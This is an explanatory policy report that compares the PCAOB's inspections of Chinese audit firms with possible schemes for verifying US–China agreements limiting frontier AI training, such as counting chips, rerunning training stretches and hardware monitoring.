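The PCAOB's inspectors examined eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and four by PwC in Hong Kong. They chose from the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. When one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day, they added another audit. The Chinese authorities delivered everything the inspectors asked for, and on 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction.

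In May 2023, the PCAOB reported that its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits they reviewed and three of the four PwC audits. Compliance Week's *PCAOB finds ‘unacceptable’ deficiency rates in first China/Hong Kong inspections* reported that the deficiencies at KPMG included poorly supported work on revenue. Such a deficiency means that the auditors had too little evidence for their opinion, but the company's accounts may still be correct.

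The PCAOB said these rates were normal for first inspections. The rates also suggest that inspectors had real access, since a staged inspection would probably have produced better audit papers. In November 2023, the board fined China-based firms a total of $7.9 million, according to *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*.

Congress had meanwhile strengthened the threat. Chinese companies now face delisting after two years without inspection (Fried and Groswald Ozery, 2024).

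The arrangement has weaknesses. Chinese companies need official approval before they give state secrets to an auditor, so some information may never reach the work papers that Americans inspect. Companies can also choose auditors outside China. A PCAOB board member said in September 2025 that most of the about 70 mainland Chinese companies that had listed in the US so far that year had done so (PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors*). The PCAOB can inspect those auditors too, but it planned to examine the trend closely.

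Two Republican committee chairmen, Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar, complained in July 2025 that the deal let Beijing control access and withhold certain information. Their letter gives no example of a document that inspectors failed to get (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2025). In February 2026, Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026).

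The inspections continue. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met senior officials, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Inspecting in Shanghai is a sign of progress, because China had made the first inspectors work from Hong Kong. According to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards and that cooperation depended on continued full access.

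### Would the same approach work for AI?

The audit case shows that China's secrecy laws don't make foreign inspection impossible. Beijing found a way to allow it once the consequences of refusing became serious enough. Three things made this possible, and an AI agreement would need all of them.

The threat of delisting worked as an incentive because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money. It would have much less effect on AI developers. Alibaba and Baidu have shares listed in New York, but Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek has no public shares.

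Access to chips might be a better incentive. Chinese labs reportedly still train their best models on Nvidia hardware in other countries, so the US could make inspection a condition of using it. Inspections could then take place outside China. But the US would have to offer reliable access in return, because a company that expects to lose the chips anyway has no reason to accept inspectors. The US has instead been tightening its chip rules.

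To check a commitment, outsiders need a record they can inspect. Accounting standards specify what auditors must write down, so an inspector can reconstruct their work months later. No comparable standard covers tests of dangerous capabilities. A simple first version could require a file for each test with the hash of the model, the questions, the settings, all the answers and the name of the person who approved the release. Zhang and colleagues want developers to repeat such tests at set intervals, which would gradually build up such a record.

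**Beijing's consent.** The Chinese authorities handed over the audit papers and arranged the interviews, and could have refused to do either. They can also withdraw consent to outside checks during a wider dispute. In August 2026, China responded to American trade measures by ending its use of US-based agencies for some factory inspections and banning dealings with an Arizona testing laboratory (The Standard's *China targets US firms and drone exports after FCC, Xinjiang actions*).

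Other features of the audit deal would be harder to carry over to AI. Reading a lab's training code might let someone build a rival lab, a risk that audit papers don't pose. China would also want to inspect American labs. The audit agreement was formally mutual, but the US government gave up almost nothing because few American companies list their shares in China. A mutual AI agreement would put Chinese inspectors in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump has said he won't open American AI to China.

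Missing something also has different consequences in AI. The PCAOB can learn a lot from eight audits, and if it overlooks a bad one, investors lose money. An AI inspector who checks eight models may miss a ninth that is the only dangerous one. The PCAOB published its findings nine months after an agreement, which would be far too slow for a model whose weights are already public.

A company can leave an inspection scheme too. Two weeks before the audit agreement, five large Chinese state-owned companies announced that they would delist from New York. They lost access to American investors, which was the threatened penalty, but an AI developer that left an inspection scheme would still have its model.

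### Checking limits on training

Nobody has run an inspection scheme for AI training, but researchers have proposed many. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements and finds up to a hundred separate measures in a single source. Much of this work focuses on chips, because large training runs need thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of electricity.

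If the two governments banned training runs above 10^26 operations, inspectors would need to know what every declared data centre was doing and whether any undeclared ones existed.

Inspectors could rerun part of the training done at declared sites. The developer would save copies of its model throughout training and give the inspectors a hash of each. The inspectors would pick some stretches of training at random, repeat them on computers they trust and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 5% of the stretches and the inspectors repeated 50, they would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^50). This requires access to the training data and code, so both governments would first need to agree on a secure place for the checks.

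*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, and rerunning work is one of the methods they use. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached from outside, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. To cheat, a government would have to defeat several layers at once. But researchers have not yet built or seriously tested many of the devices.

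Undeclared sites are harder to check. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in real training, so about 16,000 of them could reach 10^26 operations in six months. That many chips would provide only a fifth of the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Smuggled chips may already make up a third of China's compute. If 16,000 chips were spread among ordinary data centres, they would be much harder to spot by satellite than a giant new data centre.

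The problem also grows with time, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) discusses. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, a quarter as many hidden chips, about 4,000, could produce an equally capable model two years later. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary research under inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks at how inspectors might check limits on the research itself.

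A verification scheme that works inside one country may not work between rival countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that a domestic regulator and an international inspection body need substantially different things from checks built into hardware. A US regulator, for example, can search a company's offices with a court order. An international inspector in China would have to allow for the government helping the company cheat.

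Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), one of the more optimistic studies, concludes that even under pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, and some with existing hardware. Verifying compliance with rules for AI in data centres appears possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made". The work includes designing special hardware and installing it in the data centres, so if it began in earnest in 2027, inspectors might have a working system around 2030.

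On 28 July 2026, prominent people at all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in recommendations published by the think tank IFP, propose that CAISI lead a verification consortium with industry. It would set up hardware for testing the tools and build one fully verifiable data centre. They also want Washington to use its AI talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

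Governments could use human inspectors while engineers develop verification hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could count chips, read electricity meters and interview staff next year if the US and Chinese governments both let them in, but they would still miss sites that nobody had told them about.
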